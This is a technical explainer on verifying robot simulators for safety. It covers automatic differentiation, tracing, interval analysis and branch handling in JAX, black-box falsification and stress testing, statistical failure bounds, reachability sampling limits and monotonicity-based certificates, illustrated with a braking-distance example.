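# Automatic differentiation and tracing of robot simulators for safety verification

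## Simulators, derivatives and traces: what program analysis can read from code

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings change over time, given settings such as the gains of a controller, the mass of a load and the friction of a floor. It outputs a trajectory, which consists of the positions, speeds and sensor readings at each time step. One run over a fixed number of time steps is called a rollout. Engineers use rollouts to train robots, compare designs and look for unsafe behaviour before a machine gets near people.

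A simulator is a program that other programs can analyse, although most safety work treats it as a black box that takes in settings and outputs trajectories. Automatic differentiation computes a program's derivatives, exact up to rounding, by applying the chain rule to each operation. Tracing runs a program on placeholder or instrumented values to record the operations it performs. With these techniques, an engineer can use the same code that produces the trajectories to calculate how a robot's clearance from a wall changes with friction, or to bound the worst clearance over a range of frictions.

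*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, cost, scale and repeatability as reasons to work in simulation. Current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and an engineer can repeat a simulated experiment exactly, which the randomness of physical hardware prevents. The survey is mainly about how simulators differ from reality. They assume rigid links where real ones bend, replace messy contact with simple springs, and rarely model the battery. A control policy can therefore score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Program analysis does not correct these mistakes, because it extracts facts about the program, which may not hold for the robot.

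S is the simulator, θ stands for the design or policy parameters, which the engineer can choose, and φ stands for the environment parameters, such as wind or friction, which the engineer cannot choose. J is the cost of a run, a single number that is high when the run goes badly. Black-box testing uses only the inputs and outputs of S, while white-box analysis also uses the operations inside its code.

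### What counts as a model

Charles Dawson's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to*, argues for the white-box approach. Dawson notes that many formal methods, which prove properties of a system mathematically, need a mathematical model that is hard to construct. Simulation-driven methods don't need this model, but they typically rely on black-box optimization, which requires many samples. Dawson proposes that program analysis tools should construct the model automatically from the system under test. The thesis names two such tools, automatic differentiation and probabilistic programming (writing a random process as an ordinary program, so that software can reason about its likely outcomes). The engineer writes a simulator, which most robotics projects require anyway, and the tools derive the mathematics from it. *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable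 Programming* (Dawson, 2022) had already placed this kind of work in a research thread on "glass-box formal methods".

Dawson's third complaint in the thesis is that existing verification methods give little guidance on how to improve a design once they have found a failure. Derivatives help fairly directly, because the derivative of J with respect to θ shows which way to change the design. Dawson applied the methods to spacecraft control, multi-robot formations, vision-based vehicle controllers and power grids, so they aren't tied to one type of machine.

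"Mathematical model" can mean several quite different things, though, and they don't all help a safety argument equally:

- A gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which J changes when that parameter changes slightly.
- A local linear model does the same for every output at once. It uses the Jacobian Df, the matrix of first derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, and approximates f(x + dx) by f(x) + Df(x)·dx.
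- A sparsity pattern shows which entries of Df are zero whatever the settings. If ten simulated robots never interact, each one's next state depends only on its own current state, and a solver can split one large problem into ten small ones.
- An explicit formula gives the output as an expression in the inputs, which a solver or a person can then manipulate.
- A guaranteed bound is a range certain to contain the output for every input in some given range.

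Gradients and linear models describe the simulator near a single setting, so they are useful for searching but can't rule out failures. A verdict such as "no collision for any friction between 0.4 and 0.9" requires a bound, or a formula from which to derive one. The phrase "automatically construct mathematical models" therefore somewhat overstates what automatic differentiation does on its own. Consistent with this, Dawson's thesis uses derivatives to optimize designs and find failures, and the safety verification it offers is statistical.

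### The chain rule in two directions

A very small simulator is enough to show all of this. A car travelling at v metres per second brakes with constant deceleration b and stops after v²/(2b) metres. As a program:

```
def stop(v, b):
  n = v * v
  m = 2 * b
  d = n / m
  return d
```

At v = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s², the stopping distance d is 10 m. The program computes n from v, m from b, and d from n and m. The computation graph consists of these three operations and the connections between their inputs and outputs.

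Forward-mode automatic differentiation goes through the graph in execution order and computes a rate of change alongside each value. To differentiate with respect to v, the first pass starts with a rate of 1 for v and 0 for b. The product rule gives n a rate of 2·10·1 = 20. The value m doesn't depend on v, so its rate is 0. The quotient rule gives d a rate of (10·20 − 100·0)/10² = 2. A second pass, starting with 0 for v and 1 for b, gives d a rate of −2.

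Reverse mode runs the program first, keeps the intermediate values, and then goes through the graph backwards. At each step it computes how sensitive the final output is to the current value. The sensitivity of d to itself is 1. Its sensitivity to n is 1/m = 0.1, and its sensitivity to m is −n/m² = −1. Since n changes at rate 20 with v and m changes at rate 2 with b, the same backward pass gives both derivatives, 0.1·20 = 2 for v and −1·2 = −2 for b.

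| Quantity | Value | Forward pass for v | Forward pass for b | Reverse pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| n = v·v | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| m = 2·b | 10 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| d = n/m | 10 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

(The forward columns fill from top to bottom, the reverse column from bottom to top.)

The local linear model is therefore d ≈ 10 + 2·(v − 10) − 2·(b − 5). For a faster car with weaker brakes, v = 11 and b = 4, it predicts 14 m, but the true value is 121/8 = 15.125 m. The model underestimates d by more than a metre, which is an error in the dangerous direction, and the two derivatives don't indicate how large that error is.

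A black-box tester can estimate the same derivatives by finite differences, running the program at two nearby settings and dividing the change in output by the change in input. Running `stop` at b = 4.5 and b = 5.5 gives −2.02 instead of −2. A smaller step reduces this error until rounding error dominates. In *The Autodiff Cookbook*, from the documentation of the Python library JAX, one directional derivative of a small model is 1.3041 by finite differences and 1.3007 by automatic differentiation. Aehle (2024) also notes in *Automatic Differentiation of Compiled Programs* that automatic derivatives, unlike difference quotients, are accurate to machine precision.

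For a simulator with many parameters, the number of runs matters more than the accuracy. According to the JAX documentation, a forward pass takes about three times the arithmetic of running the function, with one unit each to evaluate each operation, work out its local derivative and multiply that derivative by the incoming rate. A reverse pass also takes about three evaluations. A forward pass yields one column of the Jacobian (all outputs against one input), while a reverse pass yields one row (one output against all inputs). The full matrix for a function with n inputs and m outputs therefore takes n forward passes or m reverse passes, as Stanford ASL's *Autodiff with JAX* explains.

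Suppose a controller has 1,000 parameters and the engineer wants the gradient of the single cost J. Reverse mode needs one pass, forward mode needs 1,000, and two-sided finite differences need 2,000 runs of the simulator. This largely answers Dawson's complaint about samples, because with about as much computation as a few rollouts, the engineer learns how J changes with each of the 1,000 parameters near a setting, rather than just the value of J at that setting. Forward mode is better for finding how two environment parameters affect an entire trajectory of 12,000 numbers, since it needs two passes where reverse mode would need 12,000.

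Reverse mode uses more memory in exchange for its speed. A forward pass can discard each rate once no later step uses it, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the computation. A reverse pass needs the intermediate values of the whole run. In *DiffTaichi*, a paper on a programming language for differentiable physics, Hu, Anderson and colleagues (2019) report that typical simulations have 512 to 2,048 time steps with up to a thousand parallel operations in each, so a single rollout can involve around two million intermediate values. One way to reduce memory use is checkpointing, in which the tool stores only some of the states and recomputes the rest during the reverse pass.

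*A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (Newbury, Collins and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the simulators it covered rely on automatic differentiation for their gradients. They typically use reverse mode, since the usual task has one objective and many parameters. According to the review, automatic differentiation fits badly in some simulators that compute contact forces by solving an optimization problem inside each time step. The builders of these simulators often derive the gradient by hand from the conditions that the solution must satisfy.

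### How a tool gets at the operations

All of this requires a tool that can access the individual operations. There are a few ways to provide that access, and the choice affects what an analysis can do later.

Operator overloading changes the type of the values passing through the simulator without changing its source code. In Python, the expression `v * v` calls the multiplication defined by v's type. If v is an object holding the pair (10, 1), a value and its derivative, and its multiplication applies the product rule to the second entry, the program computes derivatives as it runs.

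Source transformation instead generates a new program. *A Program whose Automatic Derivative is Wrong on All Inputs* (2026), a post from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), describes the method. After each assignment `y = e`, the tool inserts a second assignment `dy = e'`, where `e'` is the derivative of `e` by the usual rules. In `stop`, for example, it adds `dn = 2 * v * dv` after the line `n = v * v`. The result is ordinary code that a compiler can optimize. However, the tool needs all the source code ahead of time, which makes external libraries hard to include, according to seminar slides from MFEM.

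A tracing tool runs the program once and records the elementary operations it performs. In *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, Abadi and Plotkin (2020) describe the usual sequence, which is to trace the function at a given input, differentiate the trace with the chain rule, and then evaluate the derivative. The trace contains no function calls or loops because the run has already carried them out, so it is much easier to differentiate than the original program. Abadi and Plotkin list PyTorch and JAX among the systems that work this way.

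In JAX's *Tracing*, a function that prints its arguments during compilation shows placeholder objects called tracers, which carry a shape and a number type but no numerical values. Each operation on a tracer adds a line to a record called a jaxpr. For `stop`, the jaxpr would have three lines, two multiplications followed by a division. JAX's *Key concepts* describes how transformations such as differentiation and compilation then map this sequence of operations to a new one.

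For verification, the most useful product of tracing is probably the recorded list of operations. This list is a small program in a simple language, so another tool can use it for computations its creators did not plan for. Running a simulator on overloaded numbers that carry derivatives, by contrast, gives only the derivatives at one setting.

DiffTaichi combines source transformation with tracing. Hu and colleagues found that transforming the source of a whole simulator gives fast code but poor flexibility, and long compilation times when there are thousands of time steps. Plain tracing is flexible but produces slow code. DiffTaichi therefore transforms the source within each piece of a time step and records, across steps, only which pieces ran with which arguments. On a soft-body simulation with 6,400 particles, a forward and backward pass took 0.26 milliseconds, nearly as fast as code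 with hand-derived gradients (0.24) and much faster than a TensorFlow version (48.9). The DiffTaichi program was 110 lines long, compared with 460 for the hand-derived version.

### The same program on other values

A more general idea sits behind overloading and tracing. Wingate, Goodman and colleagues, in *Nonstandard Interpretations of Probabilistic Programs for Efficient Inference*, describe it with a term from mathematical logic. A nonstandard interpretation of a program replaces the values that its variables range over with values of another kind, and redefines the operators to match. The program text stays the same. Their own examples compute gradients and dependencies, and they mention bounds as another kind of information that a program can generate this way. Here is `stop` on five kinds of value:

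| Kind of value | v | b | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Number with derivative | 10 + ε | 5 | 10 + 2ε |
| Interval | [9, 11] | [4, 6] | [6.75, 15.125] |
| Symbol | v | b | v·v/(2·b) |
| Set of names | {v} | {b} | {v, b} |

The second row shows forward mode again. The symbol ε stands for a quantity whose square is zero, so (10 + ε)² is 100 + 20ε, and dividing by 10 leaves 10 + 2ε. The coefficient of ε, 2, is the derivative. Mathematicians call numbers of the form a + bε dual numbers.

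For intervals, each operator must return a range that contains every possible result. Squaring [9, 11] gives [81, 121], doubling [4, 6] gives [8, 12], and the quotient runs from 81/12 = 6.75 to 121/8 = 15.125. A function that takes input ranges and returns ranges certain to contain every output is called an inclusion function. If the tool rounds the ends of each range outwards, the method is sound, meaning that its bound is never wrong under its stated assumptions. For these speeds and braking rates, no car described by `stop` needs more than 15.125 m to stop, which no number of test runs could establish.

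The interval is exact here, but in general it is an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true set and possibly larger than it. For example, two identical cars with the same unknown v and b have the same stopping distance, so the difference is zero. Interval arithmetic instead subtracts [6.75, 15.125] from itself and returns [−8.375, 8.375], because an interval does not record how it was computed. A simulator reuses its own state at every time step, so this excess width can grow quickly over a rollout, and tools such as immrax, which computes interval bounds for whole trajectories, have to limit it.

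The symbolic row returns the explicit formula, which is the most informative result in the table but scales worst. Newbury and colleagues note that symbolic derivatives can grow exponentially with the size of the function, so simulator builders use them only for simple dynamics or a few selected components. The last row tracks dependencies by having each operator return the union of the names attached to its inputs. In a simulator with thousands of state variables, running this interpretation once gives the sparsity pattern without computing any derivative.

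Interpretations can also be combined. For example, running the derivative program on intervals gives ranges for the derivatives. Over v in [9, 11] and b in [4, 6], the derivative with respect to v lies in [1.5, 2.75] and the derivative with respect to b lies in [−3.78, −1.125]. Neither range contains zero, so throughout this region d rises with speed and falls with braking strength, and the worst case must be at v = 11, b = 4. Intervals thus let derivatives, which describe behavior near a single point, support a claim about a whole region. Laurel and Qian present an analysis called Pasado that bounds automatic derivatives in this way. On differential equation solvers from climate science, chemistry and finance, which are closely related to robot simulators, its bounds were on average 1.31 to 2.81 times more precise than those of an existing analysis.

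Computing gradients automatically takes extra time. In one experiment, Wingate and colleagues found that a sampling method using automatic gradients ran about five times slower per sample than the standard method, but its samples were better by enough to more than offset the slowdown.

### When the code branches

So far `stop` has no decisions in it. Real simulators are full of them: a foot touches the ground or it doesn't, a motor reaches its torque limit or stays below it. Suppose the brakes overheat when the car is going fast and lose a fifth of their strength, an effect that engineers call brake fade:

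```
def stop(v, b):
  if v > 10.5:
    b = 0.8 * b
  n = v * v
  m = 2 * b
  d = n / m
  return d
```

At v = 10 the condition is false, so a trace of that run contains the same three operations as before and omits the line about fade. The derivatives from this trace, 2 and −2, are correct at v = 10. But running intervals through the trace gives an upper bound of 15.125 m, which is now too low. At v = 11 and b = 4 the effective deceleration is 3.2, and the car needs 121/6.4 ≈ 18.9 m. The interval arithmetic is sound for the traced program, so the error of almost four metres comes entirely from leaving the fade line out of the trace.

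JAX handles such branches in three ways, and the differences matter for verification. In plain differentiation with `jax.grad`, the placeholders that JAX passes through the function still hold actual numbers, so Python can evaluate `v > 10.5` and follow one branch of the `if` as usual. At v = 10 and b = 5, the derivatives are 2 and −2. At v = 11 and b = 4, Python takes the other branch, and the derivatives are about 3.44 and −4.73. Both results are correct for their inputs, but neither indicates that the function has another branch.

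Compilation with `jax.jit` is stricter. Its tracers hold a shape and a number type but no value, so that the compiled code works for many inputs. JAX's *Control flow and logical operators with JIT* explains that the comparison yields a placeholder for the set {True, False}, and that JAX stops with an error because Python needs one or the other to continue. A programmer can avoid the error by declaring v static, which makes JAX trace with the actual value of v and compile again for each new value. This is fine for running the code, but it brings back the original problem for verification because each compiled version contains only one side of the branch.

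A structured conditional avoids this. The programmer replaces the `if` with `lax.cond` and passes both sides as functions. According to JAX's documentation, the library always traces both sides but executes only the one that applies. If the function runs on a batch of inputs at once, JAX converts the conditional into a selection, which computes both results and keeps the right one for each input. DiffTaichi's compiler also turns `if` statements into selections automatically before it differentiates. For safety work, JAX's error message is the better behaviour because it pushes the programmer to write the branch in a form that the record preserves, though it is an annoyance for someone who only wants speed.

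When the record contains both sides of the branch, interval analysis can handle the fading brakes. The comparison of [9, 11] with 10.5 could go either way, so the analysis evaluates both sides and takes a range that covers both results. The side without fade gives [6.75, 15.125]. On the side with fade, b lies in [3.2, 4.8], and keeping the full range of v gives [8.44, 18.91]. The combined range, [6.75, 18.91], includes the true worst case. The amount of computation depends on when the analysis merges the ranges. A simulator with one such branch per time step has 2^100 possible paths through a 100-step rollout, far too many to follow separately. Merging after every step requires only two evaluations per step but gives a looser bound.

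When JAX compiles an ordinary Python loop, it unrolls it, so a rollout of 1,000 steps becomes a record with 1,000 copies of the step. The structured loop `lax.scan` keeps a single copy and supports both forward and reverse modes of differentiation. A structured `while` loop, whose length can depend on the values inside it, supports only forward mode. A simulator that chooses its number of time steps as it runs can therefore lose reverse mode, which efficiently computes gradients with respect to many parameters. A rollout with a fixed number of steps can still use it.

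Branches can also make automatic differentiation return a wrong derivative where a correct one exists. Abadi and Plotkin give the example of a one-line function that returns 0 if x equals 0, and x otherwise. The function equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 the program takes the constant branch, and automatic differentiation returns 0. This happens with both source transformation and tracing.

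UW PLSE gives an extreme version of the example, a program that splits a floating-point number into binary digits and reassembles it. Its output always equals its input, so its derivative should be 1. But every path through the program ends on a line that returns a constant, so automatic differentiation gives 0 for every input. Changing one line from `return 1.0` to `return x`, in a branch that runs only when x is 1, leaves the function unchanged but corrects the derivative everywhere except at 0. No tool can remove the problem in general, because in 1971 the mathematician John Myhill constructed a computable function whose derivative exists but is not computable. Abadi and Plotkin respond by restricting the language. They leave a comparison undefined where its two sides are equal, and prove that the derivatives are correct wherever the program is defined.

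The program is contrived so that every floating-point number lands on a branch point, whereas the fading brakes have only one, at v = 10.5. There the stopping distance jumps (from 11.0 to 13.8 m, for b = 5), so no derivative exists, but automatic differentiation returns the slope of the unfaded side without warning. An engineer is unlikely to hit that speed exactly. Contact between bodies is more serious because the derivative can be misleading over a whole range of settings. Hu and colleagues describe a simulated bouncing ball for which the computed derivative of final height with respect to starting height is 1 when it should be −1, however small the time step.

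## Testing a simulator without reading its code

Branches and contact can make a simulator's derivatives misleading, but black-box testing doesn't need derivatives. It only runs the simulator, so it works with any program that accepts settings and returns a result. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so an open-source system can still be a black box. For example, engineers can verify some small neural networks from their weights, but a network with millions of parameters is generally too large for this, even when its weights are available.

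Testing without the code is often the only option for a commercial simulator, because the vendor may withhold both the code and the internal state of a run. Black-box search still works because it only needs a score for each run. Many models also aren't a single program. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical model of a control system as a mix of simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made look-up tables, from which it is usually infeasible to extract clean mathematics.

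Black-box tests can also run the robot's actual control software. White-box analysis often needs a version of the simulator rewritten for a particular tool, and someone then has to check that the two versions agree. The trace of `stop` that omitted brake fade gave a bound that was too low, but running the original program once at v = 11 and b = 4 gives the correct 18.9 m.

The drawback of this generality is that runs alone rarely prove that there are no failures. According to Corso and colleagues, such a proof could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs.

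### Searching for failures

The survey distinguishes three tasks. Falsification searches for any φ under which the robot breaks its safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the failing φ with the highest probability, given a model p(φ) of the environment. Failure probability estimation estimates how often failures occur when φ follows that model. In all three, φ can be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as a gust of wind at every time step.

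A search needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing. Engineers usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The robustness of a trajectory is the margin by which it satisfies the requirement. Here it is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), taken at the moment of the flight when this value is smallest. If the aircraft pass at the same altitude 800 feet apart, the robustness is 300. A negative value means a failure, so a tester can use minus the robustness as the cost J and search for settings that make J large.

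Robustness can be awkward to optimize. It has kinks, and when a requirement mixes engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute with road speed in tens, the larger numbers can hide the smaller ones.

The simplest search draws φ at random, and it's a surprisingly strong baseline. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compared falsification tools on a shared set of models, with ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 runs per attempt. One model is an automatic transmission with throttle and brake as inputs. For the requirement that engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm for ten seconds, random testing found a violation in all ten attempts, after 7.6 runs on average, fewer than any guided tool needed.

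The results were very different for the requirement that the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds. Random testing found no violations in 15,000 runs, while a guided tool called ForeSee found violations in eight of ten attempts, after about 470 runs on average. Two other guided tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found none, even though ATheNA's users had reverse-engineered the model to write a better score. So guidance can help a lot, but it's hard to know in advance which kind will work.

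Guided methods differ mainly in how they choose the next run. Simulated annealing makes a random change to φ and keeps it if J rises. If J falls, it keeps the change with a probability that is lower for larger drops, which lets the search escape from local peaks. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of J to the runs so far and uses it to pick the next one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to estimate failure probabilities as well as to find failures. ARIsTEO, which targets models that take hours per simulation, searches on a fast approximation and confirms each failure on the original model. A newer tool, GLLMPro, gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the scores of earlier runs, then simulates the inputs GPT-5 proposes. None of these methods needs gradients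 from the simulator.

Searching over whole disturbance sequences gets harder as rollouts get longer. With three possible gusts at each of 100 time steps, there are 3¹⁰⁰ sequences. Path-planning methods reduce the work by growing a tree of simulated states and reusing the early part of a trajectory for many continuations, but they usually need a simulator that can restart from a saved state. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy that picks each disturbance from the current state. It handles randomness and long rollouts better, but training can be brittle and need many runs.

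*Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings validation methods from several fields into one framework. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied algorithms from this textbook to a black-box simulation of a two-aircraft system.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may return a failure caused by a hurricane, but a failure in ordinary weather is much more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. Adaptive stress testing therefore scores each sequence of disturbances by adding up their log probabilities and subtracting a penalty λ if the run ends without a failure. A planning or reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the sequence with the highest score. Since the sum of the logs is the log of the product, the failing sequence with the highest score is also the most likely one.

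Suppose a drone flies past a wall for three time steps. The gust at each step is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the drone hits the wall if the gusts add up to 6 or more. Up to a constant, a gust of size g adds −g²/2 to the score. One gust of 6 followed by two calm steps scores −18, while three gusts of 2 score −6. Both sequences crash the drone, but the second has e¹² ≈ 163,000 times the probability density, so the search selects it. Three calm steps score −λ, where λ is the penalty for a run that doesn't end in a crash. The penalty must exceed 6 for the best-scoring run to be a crash.

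The answer depends heavily on the disturbance model p. If real gusts come in correlated bursts but p treats them as independent, the most likely failure under p may be very different from the most likely one outdoors.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a tester draws N independent settings from p(φ) and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level:

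p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. This table shows the runs required, with the time they take if each run lasts ten seconds and 1,000 copies of the simulator run in parallel:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5 minutes |
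| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 347 days |

A bound of one in a million thus takes many runs but is practical with a fast simulator. Engineers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for failure probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per mission, and the lower end of that range is impractical for most projects. The number of runs also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result, to bound the failure probability when no run has failed. Their bound requires about 1.8 trillion runs to rule out a failure probability of one in a million. It is looser because it doesn't take into account that rare failures have a small variance.

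The 3/N rule needs the runs to be independent and to follow the distribution that the robot will actually meet. It also applies to one fixed program, so a tester who changes the controller after a failure has to start counting again. An unsuccessful search doesn't qualify, because the optimizer chose the runs. (Some tools do attach statistical guarantees to a search. Khandait and colleagues describe an algorithm called Part-X that models J separately in different parts of the search space, assuming that robustness is locally continuous.)

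Even a valid bound limits only how often failures occur and doesn't rule them out. The 15,000 random runs of the transmission model put the failure rate under random inputs below 0.02%. That bound may well be correct, but ForeSee still found failing inputs repeatedly. These inputs matter only if something could steer the system towards them, such as an adversary or a driver with an unusual habit.

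Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards. The tester draws settings φ from another distribution q, and each failure counts p(φ)/q(φ) instead of 1. Suppose a robot falls when a gust drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 5% of its value, plain sampling needs about 400 million runs. If the tester centres q at 4.75 instead of 0, about half the runs fail, and about 2,000 are enough.

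However, the tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If the robot also falls when the gust is below −4.75, the true failure rate is twice as high, but a q centred at 4.75 almost never produces such a gust. The estimate is then half the true value, and its standard error looks as good as before. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) propose an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples, rather than only as the number goes to infinity. Such a guarantee consists of a bound on the error in the estimated failure probability and a confidence that the samples were good enough for the bound to hold.

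### Mapping where the robot can go

Some safety requirements concern a set of states rather than a failure rate. To show that an arm can't reach a person, an engineer wants to know its reachable set, which contains every state the arm can get into. Black-box methods estimate this set by simulating the arm from many starting states and recording where each run ends. Many guarantees for these methods bound the probability of the states they miss, but a region with tiny probability can still extend a long way towards the person.

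Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask for more. They want every point of the true set to lie within a distance r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate to lie within r of the true set. Their result makes three assumptions:

- The starting set has no infinitely thin spikes. Any small ball centred at a point of the set has at least a fraction κ of its volume inside the set. For a square κ is 1/4, because of the corners, and for a box with n dimensions it is 2⁻ⁿ.
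- The sampling neglects no part of the starting set. Its density is everywhere at least ρ times that of uniform sampling.
- Trajectories separate at a limited rate. Over a time T, the distance between two of them grows by at most a factor of e^(μT), where μ is negative if they converge.

The upper bound on the number of runs comes from a covering argument. A run ends inside the ball of radius r around a reachable state if it starts within e^(−μT)·r of a starting state that leads to that state. A random run starts this close with probability at least ρκ(e^(−μT)·r/R)ⁿ, where R measures the size of the starting set and n is the number of state variables. The tester needs enough runs to hit every ball in a collection that covers the reachable set. With balls of radius r/2, this takes about (2e^(μT)·R/r)ⁿ/(ρκ) runs, times a logarithmic factor.

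Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For fine accuracies and small enough κ, any method that uses only independent endpoints needs, in the worst case, at least

(1/(2ρκ)) · (e^(μT)·R/(2r))ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ))

runs, where δ is the allowed probability of error. Suppose the starting set is 20 times as large as the required accuracy (R/r = 20), has corners like those of a box, and trajectories neither spread nor converge. With uniform sampling and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 460 runs for two state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint, and its bound is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵. If distances can double during the rollout, the arm's bound grows by another factor of 2¹² = 4,096.

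This is a worst-case result over a family of problems. The proof keeps the dynamics fixed and compares starting sets that differ only in thin tips, which random samples are likely to miss. In verification, engineers normally know the starting set because they chose it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Unknown dynamics can probably cause a similar problem, because random samples can just as easily miss a small group of starting states that ends up somewhere unexpected. Liu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover adaptive sampling or methods that use a model.

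Their experiments show a milder version of the same growth. They simulated arms with two to four links in the physics engine MuJoCo, using up to 3,000 samples, and measured how fast the error fell. The fitted rates imply that halving the error takes this many times more samples:

| Links | State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 11 |
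| 4 | 8 | 25 | 19 |

The adversarial version uses half its budget on random starting states. It then shifts each one in a direction meant to push its endpoint outwards and runs the simulator again. Finding the best direction requires the Jacobian of the rollout, but the experiment used the identity matrix instead to avoid differentiating the simulator. At 3,000 samples, this rough substitute reduced the error by 59% for the two-link arm and by 13% for the four-link arm. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation could supply the best direction, but the experiment did not measure how much that would help.

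The number of samples needed grows with dimension, but this is much less of a problem when trajectories converge. In a two-variable system that spirals inwards, the number needed for a fixed accuracy fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 after 2.75 time units.

### Adding one fact about the system

A black-box tester can do far better with some knowledge that the runs don't provide. In `stop`, with or without brake fade, a faster car always needs more distance to stop, and stronger brakes always shorten that distance. A tester who knows this needs only two runs to cover every speed from 9 to 11 and every braking strength from 4 to 6. The best case (v = 9, b = 6) and the worst case (v = 11, b = 4) give the same range that interval analysis found by reading the code, 6.75 to 18.9 m.

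The general property is monotonicity. A system with step function f is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. Then, for any state x in a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) in every variable. Two runs, one from a and one from b, therefore bound the next state for the whole box, even though a twelve-dimensional box has 4,096 corners. The bounds also hold where f jumps and has no derivative.

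Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to prove safety for all time with a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most c on all starting states, above c on all unsafe ones, and can't rise past c as the system runs. They train a monotone neural network to serve as B and divide the state space into boxes. In the simplest version, the check on each box is that if B(a) ≤ c, then B(f(b)) ≤ c. This is enough because, for any x in the box with B(x) ≤ c, a ≤ x implies B(a) ≤ c, so the check guarantees B(f(b)) ≤ c. Since f(x) ≤ f(b), B(f(x)) is at most c too. With disturbances, the check uses the lowest and highest disturbance values in the same way.

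In favourable cases, the method needs far fewer samples. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables using 13,666 samples, in about 13 minutes. On a population model with 50 variables, their method needed 57 samples, while a method based on a bound on f's rate of change ran out of memory, having used a million samples on the two-variable version. They prove that the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with dimension if the number of boxes doesn't grow with dimension, but the number of boxes may have to grow. In a traffic example with two variables, four boxes were too few to certify safety, and the refined division had 103,000.

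The method also requires unsafe states to be "upper closed", meaning that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. This suits traffic density or drug concentration. It suits a robot avoiding an obstacle in the middle of a room less well, because moving further in the same direction takes the robot past the obstacle to safety.

More importantly, the method assumes monotonicity without testing it. Suppose `stop` contained, instead of brake fade, a brake booster that raised b by a fifth above 10.5 m/s. The run at v = 11 and b = 4 would give 12.6 m, but a car at exactly 10.5 m/s would need 13.8 m, so the run would not give the worst case. Someone who can read the code could check whether f is monotone. On a suitable region, a differentiable f is monotone exactly when no entry of Df is negative, and running the derivative program on intervals can prove that none is.

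Many robots would fail the check. When a mass on a spring moves to the right, the spring reduces its rightward speed, so the corresponding entry of Df is negative. The same is true of most controllers that pull a joint back to a target. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the interactions that raise a variable from those that lower it. To build this embedding, an engineer has to know which interactions raise each variable and which lower it. Their benchmarks are networks of traffic, oscillators, populations and ribosomes.

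### Learning how fast trajectories separate

Fan and colleagues' tool DryVR treats a system's decisions as a white box and its motion as a black box. In an automatic emergency brake, for example, a fairly small piece of code decides when and how long to brake, while the vehicle's motion depends on hundreds of parameters. The engineer supplies a graph of modes, such as cruising and braking, with a time range for each switch between them, and a simulator that runs the vehicle in any one mode.

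For each mode, DryVR needs to know how much a small difference in the starting state can grow. It looks for constants K and γ such that any two trajectories x(t) and y(t) satisfy

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ K · exp(γt) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

Taking logarithms turns this into the problem of finding a straight line. For each pair of simulated trajectories and each time t, the tool plots the log of the growth in distance against t. Any line above all the points gives valid constants for those runs, with slope γ and intercept ln K.

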